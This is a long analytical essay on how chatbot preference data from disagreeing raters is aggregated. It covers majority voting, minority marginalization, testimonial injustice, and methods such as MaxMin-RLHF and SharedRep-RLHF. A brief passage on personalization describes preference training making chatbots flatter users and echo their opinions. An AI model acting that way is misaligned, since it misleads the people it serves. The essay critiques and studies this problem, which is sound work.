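An average from three raters can't show much about whether a reply divides people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments per item, using 50 open-ended prompts such as requests for a motto or a metaphor. For each prompt, people rated 15 replies from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of replies, for a total of 31,250 judgments.

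The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four automated judges. The scores followed the human averages less closely among replies that people rated about equally and among those they disagreed about most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these systems are poorly calibrated in such cases because developers tend to assume that people share a single notion of quality.

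The conclusion is plausible, but correlations tend to fall whenever researchers keep only items with similar average ratings. Suppose the average human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and a model's score equals the average plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The correlation is 0.71, but it falls to 0.45 among replies whose averages have a standard deviation of only 0.5, although the model is just as accurate. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation, because an average of 25 ratings is less certain when the ratings are far apart. Some of the decline would therefore occur even with an ideal training method. *Diverging Preferences* provides more direct evidence. In its HelpSteer2 test, a reward model's scores for two replies were almost as far apart when raters disagreed about which was better as when they agreed.

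Jiang and colleagues also use the average rating to decide which replies are of similar quality. An average can hide a split, as with the panorama that divided its viewers. A system could therefore be well calibrated by this standard without showing that a reply delights half its readers and annoys the rest.

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for a different claim, that language models repeat themselves and one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three parts of the case for it:

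- **The main example.** The original paper reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In new responses from 15 models, the re-analysis found that 80.5% used a river, while the rest of the metaphors were spread over many other images. In responses that the original researchers supplied, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.
- **The standard of comparison.** The original paper compared replies to the same prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. But even replies that express different ideas have a typical similarity of 0.70–0.72 if they answer the same prompt, and 20–32% of such pairs exceed the threshold of 0.8 that the original paper used. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody has compared it with how much people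 repeat one another.
- **The remedy.** The original paper concluded that developers need to change how they train models. The re-analysis found that rewording the prompt made replies more varied by several measures, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that the published evidence doesn't establish that the "hivemind" is real, but that they haven't settled whether it is. Their three objections concern what models write and don't address the 25 human ratings per item or the comparison with reward models. The concern about calibration therefore has to be judged on its own evidence.

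The results also help explain why the default reply matters. The less common metaphors were already available without retraining, and the most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of classifiable replies. Users can often get an unusual metaphor if they know to ask for one, but otherwise they will usually get the river metaphor.

### Training with disagreement kept or removed

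Developers can also remove minority judgments before training begins. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 replies to prompts about gender, with about three raters per reply. An uncensored chatbot had written the replies, so many were offensive. Raters gave different scores on a five-point scale in 85% of cases.

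The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, then scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average reductions, compared with the untrained models, were:

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
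| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One randomly selected rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

The comparison doesn't isolate disagreement, because the training sets differ in size. The full set has 5,475 toxicity ratings, but a majority vote leaves at most one for each of the 1,761 replies, and requiring full agreement leaves roughly 260. The small set probably explains much of the poor result for full agreement. Size can't be the whole explanation, since averaging also leaves one rating per reply and does nearly as well as keeping them all. But averaging also removes disagreement, because a 1 and a 5 average to 3, just as two 3s do.

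Another likely reason is that a majority vote works badly with three raters and five options. When two or three raters all chose different scores, there was no majority, and the researchers broke the tie at random. The "majority" rating was then one person's rating, which would explain why majority voting did little better than random selection. The experiment is good evidence against this way of merging ratings, but weaker evidence that minority views made the difference.

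It also matters whose ratings developers use. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants', and models trained on liberals' ratings outscored those trained on conservatives' by a similar amount. These effects were small but statistically significant. The prompts all concerned gender, and the participants came from two countries, so the results may not apply to other subjects or populations.

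Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, but the scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness. The human raters had applied different standards. The odds that a Black participant would give a reply a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than for a White participant, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, politics and country. If GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to that of the White participants, a model could score lower because it learned the Black participants' standard well. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time, so the scores weren't arbitrary, but some groups might still reject them. Researchers would have to ask Black users whether they find a model trained on their ratings more emotionally aware.

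## When being outvoted becomes marginalization

Losing a vote is an ordinary part of living with other people. Someone who dislikes the music in a waiting room has lost a vote of sorts, but nobody has marginalized her. The argument's fifth premise makes a larger claim, that discounting legitimate deviations puts the people who have them at a lasting disadvantage. It is easy to confuse this with a single lost vote, with a loss of welfare, or with having others treat one's judgment as an error. Four invented cases show that these can occur separately:

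| Case | Loses the vote? | Loses much welfare? | Loses persistently? | Judgment treated as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dislikes today's waiting-room music | Yes | No | No | No |
| A student asks about college once and doesn't hear about a grant, because most raters found it irrelevant | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A user slightly prefers paragraphs but always gets lists | Yes | No | Yes | No |
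| A rater correctly spots a spelling mistake, but her vote counts for little because she prefers religious consolation | No | No | Perhaps not | Yes |

The student's loss is the most serious, though she loses only once. The user who always gets lists has a lasting but trivial disadvantage. The fifth premise is most plausible when the same people keep losing on something that matters to them.

### The same fifth every time

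Suppose 100 people vote on ten questions, and each vote splits 80 to 20. If a random 20 people dissent each time, each person loses two votes on average. A person has about a 3% chance of losing five or more, and about a one in ten million chance of losing all ten. If the same 20 people dissent every time, they lose all ten votes and the other 80 lose none.

Many real groups would fall between these extremes. In the middle row below, 20 people each have a 60% chance of dissenting on any question, and the other 80 each have a 10% chance:

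| Who dissents | Average losses among the 20 | Average losses among the 80 | Share of answers that satisfy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth each time | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| Mostly the same 20 | 6 | 1 | 80% |
| Always the same 20 | 10 | 0 | 80% |

A company that measures only average satisfaction would see 80% in all three cases. It has to count each person's losses to tell the cases apart.

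Chatbot data probably don't resemble the bottom row. If the same users dissented on most questions, their past choices should help predict their later ones, but Eldagla and colleagues found that using past choices didn't improve predictions in two real datasets. People can still lose persistently on one subject. Suppose religious language matters in one question out of 50, and a religious user agrees with the majority about everything else. Over 500 questions she loses ten times, while someone whose dissent is random loses about 100 times. But she loses every time religion matters, so developers would have to count losses by subject as well as by person to detect the pattern.

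### Persistent minorities in a democracy

Political theorists call a group that always loses a persistent minority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes this from majority tyranny, because a majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well, but the two groups never agree on what good treatment is. Raters who choose secular consolation may be in this position, since they are picking the reply they would find kind. According to the entry, people have an interest in correcting one another's biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them, and a group that never gets its way loses on both counts.

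The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that a democratic assembly publicly treats citizens as equals by giving each an equal say, and that this principle explains both why people should obey the assembly and when they need not. According to the encyclopedia's account of his view, a society with a persistent minority publicly treats that group as inferior, which weakens the assembly's authority, at least over the group's members.

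Giving everyone one vote doesn't prevent marginalization. If 80 of 100 people always vote together, the other 20 can't change any result. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that the usual defence of majority rule overlooks the power of numbers and therefore can't explain this inequality of power.

The American legal scholar Lani Guinier looked for voting rules that would help minorities. Boston Review's *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a review of her 1994 book of that name, first explains why minorities may not need help. In its example, a district has 45 white Democrats, 35 white Republicans and 20 African American voters. The Democrats need six more votes for a majority and the Republicans need 16, so both parties have a reason to offer the African American voters something. That incentive disappears when voting is polarized by race. If the Democrats would lose ten white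 votes by winning six African American ones, they won't try to win them.

Guinier's main proposal was cumulative voting, in which a larger district elects several representatives and each voter has as many votes as there are seats. With five seats, 20 voters out of 100 can give one candidate all 100 of their votes. The other 80 voters have 400 votes, or only 80 each for five candidates, so they can't keep the minority's candidate out.

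The case for majority rule is weaker for chatbots than for legislatures. A law has to be the same for everyone, but a company can give religious users religious replies without changing what anyone else gets, so it can appeal to a minority without losing the majority. Users can also switch chatbots, although this helps only if the alternatives differ. Guinier, in *Full Representation is Fair for Everyone*, says that if the majority in one district is the majority in every district, even a 49% minority is not really represented. Chatbots may present a similar problem, since Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all of 21 language models leaned towards secular and self-expression values in English.

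Boston Review also points out that a group with a fair chance of success may keep losing because its proposals are bad, so losses alone don't show unfairness. For example, people who think that 17 × 24 is 398 will lose every vote among competent judges, but the judges don't wrong them by giving the right answer. Repeated losses are therefore evidence of marginalization only if the losing preferences meet conditions for legitimacy, such as not depending on a checkable mistake.

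Guinier didn't want to abandon majority rule. *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier* emphasizes that her reforms would protect people with minority opinions, whatever their race. The title refers to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a majority can tyrannize people through social pressure as well as through laws. A chatbot that repeatedly treats secular consolation as the normal kind could add to such pressure on religious people, even though it can't punish them. Mill also thought silencing a dissenter harms the people who disagree with her, because they lose the chance to find out that they are wrong, so on his view discarding a minority's judgments harms the majority too.

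### Whether a discounted rater suffers testimonial injustice

People can also wrong someone by not believing her. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses that term for cases in which a hearer's prejudice makes him give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson's lawyer shows that the attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury still doesn't believe Robinson. Fricker interprets the jurors as sincerely thinking he is guilty because prejudice has distorted their judgment.

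Her other example is closer to the distinction between quality and taste. In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murdering her fiancé. The fiancé's father answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." By classing her suspicion as intuition, he avoids having to examine it.

A rater can lose credibility in similar ways. In the earlier example of ten raters, the statistical procedure estimated the two religious raters' accuracy at 58%, although they were right about spelling 90% of the time. Fricker says that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that she is telling the truth, and by that standard the procedure gives the two raters too little credibility. A developer who calls a rater's choice "mere taste" is doing something more like the reply to Marge, because the developer then needn't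 consider whether the secular reply really is cold.

By Fricker's definition, however, neither case is testimonial injustice unless prejudice is the cause. She imagines a philosopher who looks up an ethicist employed in a medical department, mistakes him online for a medical doctor and gives too little weight to his views on ethics. Fricker calls this an innocent error and thinks it wouldn't be testimonial injustice even if the web search were careless. A developer who doesn't know that his raters have different religious views may have made the same kind of mistake. Prejudice becomes the cause if someone explains the error and he leaves it in place because he thinks religious people are irrational.

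Using a statistical model to weight votes can involve testimonial injustice, even though the model has no beliefs about anyone's credibility. The model multiplies each vote by a number that determines how far the rater can change the result. People chose this procedure, called the number "accuracy" and decided to act on it, and their prejudice can enter through these choices. A rater can also introduce prejudice by marking down text in a dialect she associates with uneducated people. Fricker notes that a speaker's accent often affects how much credibility hearers give her, and a dialect could have the same effect in writing.

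The objection is stronger when nobody involved is prejudiced. Fricker allows that social power can operate without any particular person exercising it, as when a group tends not to vote because its members think of politics as something for other people. This could describe a pipeline in which nobody is at fault but the same raters always lose influence. The result still wouldn't be testimonial injustice, because she thinks that wrong must come from something ethically bad in a hearer's judgment. She also says that this is largely a matter of terminology, and that others may call innocent errors a weak form of the injustice. Under either name, the two religious raters have a reason to complain, because the procedure gives their correct judgments too little weight.

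### One system with two descriptions

Comparing two hypothetical chatbots that respond identically to every prompt isolates the effect of the word "quality". One company says its chatbot follows what most users prefer, and the other says its chatbot follows quality. A religious user gets the same secular consolation from both, so any difference in their effects must come from what people do with the descriptions.

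A company that calls the majority's preference "quality" claims authority for it. A user who learns that most people prefer the secular reply can think, "I'm not like most people." If the company tells her that the secular reply is better, she has some reason to doubt her own judgment, though that reason is weaker than it seems if the company's only evidence is a vote. She may also stop looking for a reply that would have comforted her more.

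Calling the majority's preference "quality" may not protect the company from challenge. A claim about popularity is harder to dispute by argument, since pointing out that a reply is cold doesn't change how many people liked it. People can give reasons against a claim about quality, and a company that makes such a claim should be willing to consider them. If it answers every criticism by citing the votes, the user has a real grievance, because the company says the reply is good but will defend only the claim that it is popular.

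The descriptions also suggest different obligations, since a company that thinks it already gives the best reply may see no duty to offer an alternative. This difference doesn't affect anyone's replies while the two chatbots remain identical, but it could affect what each company builds next.

Describing the score as quality has no effect if no user or developer reads the description. The description is therefore a smaller part of the problem than the replies, and changing it wouldn't help a user who still can't get the reply she wants. An experiment could measure the description's effect by showing people the same reply, telling half that most users preferred it and half that it had the highest quality, and counting how many in each group asked for something else.

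### The evidence in The Consensus Trap

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of research on data annotation (labelling examples for AI systems). They conclude that settling disagreements by majority vote is a primary source of demographic discrimination. They object to treating people as "noisy sensors" whose differences are errors to correct statistically. They think measures of agreement make this worse, because a project can raise its score by removing the people who disagree.

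For their review, Munir and colleagues screened 30,897 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 346. Three of the researchers then read these papers and grouped the findings by theme. This method can show which problems researchers describe and how those problems might arise, but not how often majority voting harms minorities or by how much, because the team didn't combine the studies' results into an estimate.

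The evidence on the central claim is also narrower than the review's total of 346 papers suggests. The review lists 21 papers under its heading on majority voting, and only 29 of the 346 are mainly about AI alignment or learning from human feedback. It cites two papers for its statement that consensus typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. That default is likely where most raters are Western, White men, but the Arabic-speaking raters in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study would produce a different one. The review also criticizes the dominance of the Global North and similar populations in the field, but 72.8% of the papers it covers focus on them.

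In one experiment, developers chose the demographic makeup of a simulated jury, and changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. This is good evidence that the verdict can depend on who votes. It doesn't show which verdicts were right, or that the same people were persistently in the minority.

The review also describes a harm to raters. Some workers hide their views and guess what the company wants because they fear it won't pay them otherwise. A rater whose pay depends on agreeing with others can lose income for an honest judgment, which harms her even if she never uses the chatbot. When raters hide their views, the minority also looks smaller to developers. If half of the 20 religious raters in a group of 100 voted with the majority to protect their pay, an 80–20 split would look like 90–10.

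### Having to ask

The best reply to the fifth premise is that a personal adjustment removes the harm. If a religious user says once that she finds comfort in her faith, and the chatbot remembers, she may get the responses she wants for years. Telling the chatbot once takes little effort, and much less than making the many choices a system may need to infer her preference.

But some users won't ask for a different kind of reply. They may not know that the chatbot can give one, or may not want to tell a company about their religion, especially just after a death. Suppose 20 out of 100 grieving users want religious consolation and 12 of them ask for it. Satisfaction rises from 80% to 92%, but all eight people who still get the wrong reply belong to the minority.

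The chatbot could instead ask all 100 users what gives them strength. This costs the 80 secular users a step they didn't need, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much trouble the question causes. In the earlier example, getting the preferred reply was worth 3 to a religious user and 0.5 to a secular one. If answering the chatbot's question or making a request costs each person c, the two policies have these total costs:

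- Waiting for requests costs 12c + 8 × 3 = 12c + 24.
- Asking everyone costs 100c.

Asking everyone is better if c is below about 0.27, a little over half of what a secular user gains from getting the reply he prefers. This assumes that utilities are comparable between people and that everyone who answers gets the right reply. When someone is grieving, c could easily be that low for a brief question, but it probably isn't worth interrupting everyone to ask whether to use bullet points.

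An adjustment that works for the user can still leave her judgment discounted. If the company records a drop in quality each time it gives her a religious reply, developers may later remove the option. And if her choices affect only her own profile, they can't correct the majority's mistakes, even though her objection that the secular reply is cold might have helped secular users too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists correcting such mistakes among the interests a persistent minority loses.

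Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. When a forum uses a shared score to remove "low-quality" posts, a post either stays up or comes down. If the score is lower for posts in African American Language, someone who writes in it can't restore her post by changing her own settings, and neither can people who would have liked to read the post.

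## Reasons to keep a shared standard of quality

A forum with no shared standard would have to keep spam and threats along with posts in African American Language. The harm that a consensus can do to people in the minority is therefore a reason to limit its use, but not necessarily to abandon it. Suppose 80% of people choose secular consolation. Developers can use this fact in four ways:

- As a starting estimate, it is a guess about what a new user wants, which evidence about her can replace.
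- As a default, it determines what she gets until she asks for something else. (A system can estimate that she probably wants the secular reply and still ask her first.)
- As a minimum requirement, it rules out religious consolation whatever she says.
- As a verdict, it makes the secular reply the better one, so anyone who disagrees is mistaken.

There are four main arguments for a shared standard, and they support different uses.

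### Requirements that should not vary with taste

A reply that most people like can still do serious harm. A patient who asks how much of a painkiller she can take needs an accurate answer, even if she and most raters would prefer a more reassuring one. A system should therefore meet some requirements for every user.

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) set a non-negotiable floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how a system may pursue it. For example, a chatbot may draft a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a treatment's chances of success to make a patient stick to it, even if doing so would improve her health.

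This floor differs greatly from the population reward. Kazeev and Phan argue that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, and that raters without expertise judge by fluency, confidence and length. So most raters can prefer a reply that falls below the floor.

It is less clear whether the floor itself rests on a consensus. Kazeev and Phan give three reasons for it:

1. People want accurate and honest AI when they reflect, and these goals are "already broadly accepted across cultures".
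2. Each requirement has a test other than approval. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on outcomes, honesty on the model's own probabilities, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone.
3. Accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal.

The appeal to broad acceptance rests on a consensus, although that consensus is about people's considered aims rather than their clicks. If it were the only reason for a shared minimum standard, the standard would disappear once enough people changed their minds. An objective test isn't enough either. Counting words is an objective test of length, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to want short replies. A better reason is that accuracy is useful, which doesn't depend on a majority agreeing. A patient who is wrong about her medication may fail to get what she wants, whether that is a long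 life or an afternoon without pain.

Usefulness to the user doesn't justify the whole floor. A bribe may serve the person who pays it, and the reason to refuse to help is that bribery harms other people. Kazeev and Phan also want the floor to exclude support for caste segregation and domestic violence. But someone can favour segregation without getting any fact wrong, and Kazeev and Phan report that physical punishment of children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. To exclude such preferences, the floor must also include the condition for legitimate deviations, which is that satisfying them must not wrong anyone.

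Some of their evidence that majorities violate the floor is also weak. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but a person who hates bribery could agree with that. Better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

The main danger of a minimum standard is that developers could gradually add the majority's tastes to it, for instance by counting a familiar style as part of competence. Kazeev and Phan guard against this by letting the user's goal determine which outcome counts. They would call career advice incompetent if it assumed individualist values that the user doesn't hold. By the same rule, secular consolation is a poor reply to someone who finds strength only in her faith. The argument therefore supports a minimum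 standard that isn't set by consensus.

### Learning about a minority from everyone

The second argument, a statistical one, is that pooled data may serve a minority better than separate data would. A small group supplies few choices, so a system that learns about the group from those choices alone will make large errors. If the group's members share some preferences with everyone else, other people's choices can reduce those errors.

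Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a separate reward model for each group. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model.) Their method has four steps:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each rater to the one that best predicts her choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own raters, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
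3. Calculate the average reward that each group gets from the chatbot's current replies.
4. Train the chatbot to increase the reward of the group that gets the least, then return to step 3.

In tests of the MaxMin method on simulated users with different preferences, when the majority group was ten times as large as the minority, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbots with the original one on 50 prompts. Judged by the minority's preferences, the chatbot trained with the single reward model beat the original 45% of the time, and the MaxMin chatbot beat it 60% of the time.

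That comparison probably overstates MaxMin's advantage, because MaxMin seems to have learned from groups of equal size. With equal groups, the single reward model reached 52%. For two other pairs of groups, MaxMin's advantage over this fairer baseline was at most three percentage points, which could easily be chance with 50 prompts.

Helping the worst-off group also isn't the same as helping the minority. In the earlier example, secular users value the secular reply 0.5 more than the religious one, and religious users value the religious reply 3 more than the secular one. If each group's less preferred reply is worth zero and a single chatbot gives the secular reply a fraction q of the time, secular users get 0.5q on average and religious users get 3(1 − q). The lower of these averages is highest when the two are equal, at q = 6/7, so a chatbot that does the most for the worst-off group gives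 the secular reply about 86% of the time. Secular users get their preferred reply more often because it is worth less to them.

This result also depends on where each group's scale starts, and that can't be inferred from preference pairs. If both replies were worth 1 more to religious users, secular users would always be worse off, so the chatbot would always give the secular reply.

MaxMin works less well when the worst-off group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated one of the MaxMin experiments and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the two groups got similar results. If 1% of the 10,000 choices in a dataset come from the minority, MaxMin has to learn that group's reward from 100 choices. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of choices, so they will be about ten times as large as with 10,000.

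SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a set of criteria from everyone's choices and a separate set of weights for each group. It then trains the chatbot for the worst-off group, as MaxMin does. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on film reviews and school mathematics. In mathematics, the simulated majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions, but both gave some weight to correctness. The minority's average scores were:

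| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A chatbot trained on the true preferences scored 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics. SharedRep came closer to these scores than MaxMin whenever the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but MaxMin did better in mathematics at 15% and 20%. At 20%, MaxMin also won 31.7% of its mathematics comparisons with the chatbot trained on the true preferences, while SharedRep won 22.8%, although Mukherjee and colleagues write that SharedRep "again dominates" on win rates in mathematics. Luck in training may explain some of the differences, since MaxMin's mathematics score was higher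 when the minority supplied 1% of the data than when it supplied 5% or 10%.

The results suggest that pooling helps most when a group has little data of its own. But the researchers gave the two groups something in common in both tasks, and pooling can only help with what people share. A system can learn to recognize religious language from everyone's choices, but it can't learn from secular users' choices how much a religious user wants it. The argument therefore supports using pooled data for a starting estimate and shrinking toward it less as the system learns more about a group or person, but it doesn't support treating the average weights as correct.

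### Risks of unrestricted personalization

A system that gives people whatever they choose will also give them things they choose for bad reasons. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists the dangers of chatbots that learn each user's preferences and values. Such a chatbot may confirm what a user already believes, guess her values from her demographic group, make her dependent on it or collect intimate information. Widespread use may also divide people into groups that no longer see the same information. At the time, personalization had not yet reached public chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the paper relies heavily on research about recommender systems and social media, and it identifies plausible dangers without measuring them.

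Training a chatbot on one user's choices can amplify a small weakness for flattery, just as ordinary training amplifies a majority's preferences. Suppose she picks a flattering reply over a candid one 60% of the time. If the chatbot gave both replies equally often before training, then with β = 0.1 the flattering reply's share rises to 98%. She then has few chances to choose a candid reply, so her later choices can do little to correct the system. A prejudice could become entrenched in the same way.

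A shared reward doesn't avoid these problems. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary preference training already makes chatbots repeat users' opinions, and a majority's prejudice can enter the population reward without any personalization. The "shared" feedback may also come from very few people. In one project, about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data. A chatbot trained on such data is already personalized to the workers rather than its users.

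Gârbacea (2026) raises concerns about both approaches in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Gârbacea warns that a personalized system could gradually shift users' preferences towards whatever is profitable, or make their current values so comfortable that they never reconsider them. Gârbacea also cites research by Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after people had used language models extensively. Gârbacea takes this as a sign that training on aggregated preferences suppresses differences of opinion. That is plausible, though developers may also train chatbots to avoid taking sides.

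Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control over a chatbot. National or international rules set limits that nobody can remove, companies can add their own requirements, and users adjust the chatbot within those bounds. A user could then get religious consolation from the chatbot, but a landlord couldn't get its help turning away tenants because of their dialect.

The risks of personalization therefore support a minimum requirement that applies to majorities as well as individuals. They also support some cautious defaults, such as giving candid feedback even to a user who tends to click on praise. But consensus is a poor source for those defaults, since most people may enjoy praise too.

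### One response for many people

Sometimes one response has to serve people who want different things. Suppose a hospital prints a single condolence card for all bereaved families and asks a chatbot to write the text. It could be secular, religious or a mixture of the two. Here are invented scores out of ten:

| Text | Value to a secular family | Value to a religious family | Average if 20% are religious | Average if 40% are religious |
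|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Religious | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A majority vote selects the secular text whether 20% or 40% of families are religious. The average selects the secular text at 20% and the mixed text at 40%. A rule that protects the worst-off family selects the mixed text in both cases. The hospital must choose some way to combine the families' interests, but it doesn't have to choose majority rule. Even if a religious family loses fairly under majority rule, the secular card is still a poor one for them.

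This argument applies only when people have to share a response. Chakraborty and colleagues aim to build one chatbot for everyone, yet their method sorted every simulated user into the right group after four rounds. A developer with that information could train a chatbot for each group, or tell a single chatbot which group it is serving. Cost may be a good reason not to do either. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a cheaper way to combine preferences, describes MaxMin training as unstable and expensive even for one chatbot. But developers who decide on these grounds should say they are saving money, not claim that each user gets the best reply.

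Even a fully personalized system needs some shared rules. A rule against helping landlords discriminate would be useless if landlords could switch it off. People who disagree about such rules need a way to decide, and a vote may be fair. The need to share a response or a rule can therefore justify using a consensus as a default and sometimes to set a minimum requirement. It justifies treating the consensus as a verdict on quality only when the aim is to please as many people as possible, as with music in a waiting room.

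### The case for personalized preferences

Gârbacea argues that the harm of averaging preferences adds up, because a user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a reply that is wrong for her on all three. Gârbacea recommends learning each person's preferences and reports that personalized models did 15–30% better than other models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text.

Personalization can leave some users worse off. A profile based on very few choices can make predictions worse, and users have to provide feedback and give up some privacy, which Kirk and colleagues list as drawbacks. Gârbacea is therefore too optimistic in calling personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. Nobody loses only if the system learns accurate profiles and users don't mind what it takes to get them.

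Gârbacea also appeals to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow, an economist, proved in 1950 that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Gârbacea concedes that these conditions don't transfer directly to reward models, but draws the broader lesson that no way of combining different preferences is neutral. The hospital's choice of card is an example. But deciding what a system may personalize isn't neutral either, and Gârbacea wants common limits on personalization, set through open deliberation.

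Those limits divide a chatbot's behaviour into three kinds. Style, tone and length can vary freely. Value-laden topics and emotionally charged situations need safeguards. Accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm must stay the same for everyone. Kazeev and Phan also keep accuracy fixed and let style and many value questions vary, so the two papers differ less than their titles suggest, and neither treats the population reward as the final standard.

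Gârbacea's requirement that systems be accurate for every user is more convincing than the reason given for it. The paper's principle is that a system may personalize what mainly affects the user, but what affects other people must stay the same for everyone. A user's false belief about their own diet mainly affects that user, so this principle would allow a chatbot to encourage it. A better reason to correct the user is that true beliefs are useful for almost any goal.

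Consolation is value-laden and emotionally charged, so it needs safeguards. If the safeguard is to give the reply most people like, a secular user gets what he wants without extra scrutiny, but a religious user doesn't.

Although the position paper argues for personalization, it also recommends splitting rewards into a personal part and a universal part, to keep "shared knowledge about universal quality dimensions". Calling the universal part "quality" would be reasonable if developers based it on checks of accuracy and safety instead of fitting it to everyone's choices.

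## Other ways to draw the line between quality and taste

When raters pick the better of two replies, their votes can reflect accuracy, popularity or their own taste, so developers who want a score for accuracy and safety need more than those votes. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate these judgments, and each draws the line between quality and taste in a different place.

### Asking separate questions

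The simplest remedy is to ask raters more than one question. A secular rater might answer four questions about the two consolations like this:

| Question | Her answer | What developers can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Does either reply say anything false? | No | Removing errors for every user |
| Which replies would be acceptable for a grieving user who might want them? | Both | Deciding what the chatbot may offer |
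| Which would you prefer to receive? | The secular one | Her own user profile |
| What should everyone receive if the chatbot knows nothing about them? | A question about what gives them strength | Choosing a default |

This approach defines quality as what the first two questions measure, so her preference for the secular reply no longer counts against the religious one. A single vote for "the better reply" would have hidden three of her four answers.

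*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes for asking raters such questions. Descriptive annotation surveys what raters themselves believe, for example by asking which consolation they would like to receive, so disagreement is information about their views. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply a rule that someone else has written, for example by judging whether a reply meets a company's written policy on grief. Disagreement then means that a rater has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear.

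To show the difference, they divided 60 people at random into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (corrected for chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
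| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal feelings, and the disagreements within both groups were about much the same posts. The same is probably true when raters are asked to pick the more "helpful" reply. Without detailed guidelines, they will tend to use their own standards, even though the request sounds like it calls for a shared one.

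The high agreement in the last group shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but the rule could still be a bad one. If a company's guidelines said that consolation must never mention religion, raters could apply them almost perfectly, and the rule, instead of a majority vote, would override religious users' preferences. Röttger and colleagues point out that a written rule at least lets people see and challenge the belief behind it. They also warn that whoever writes the rule may disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in the process.

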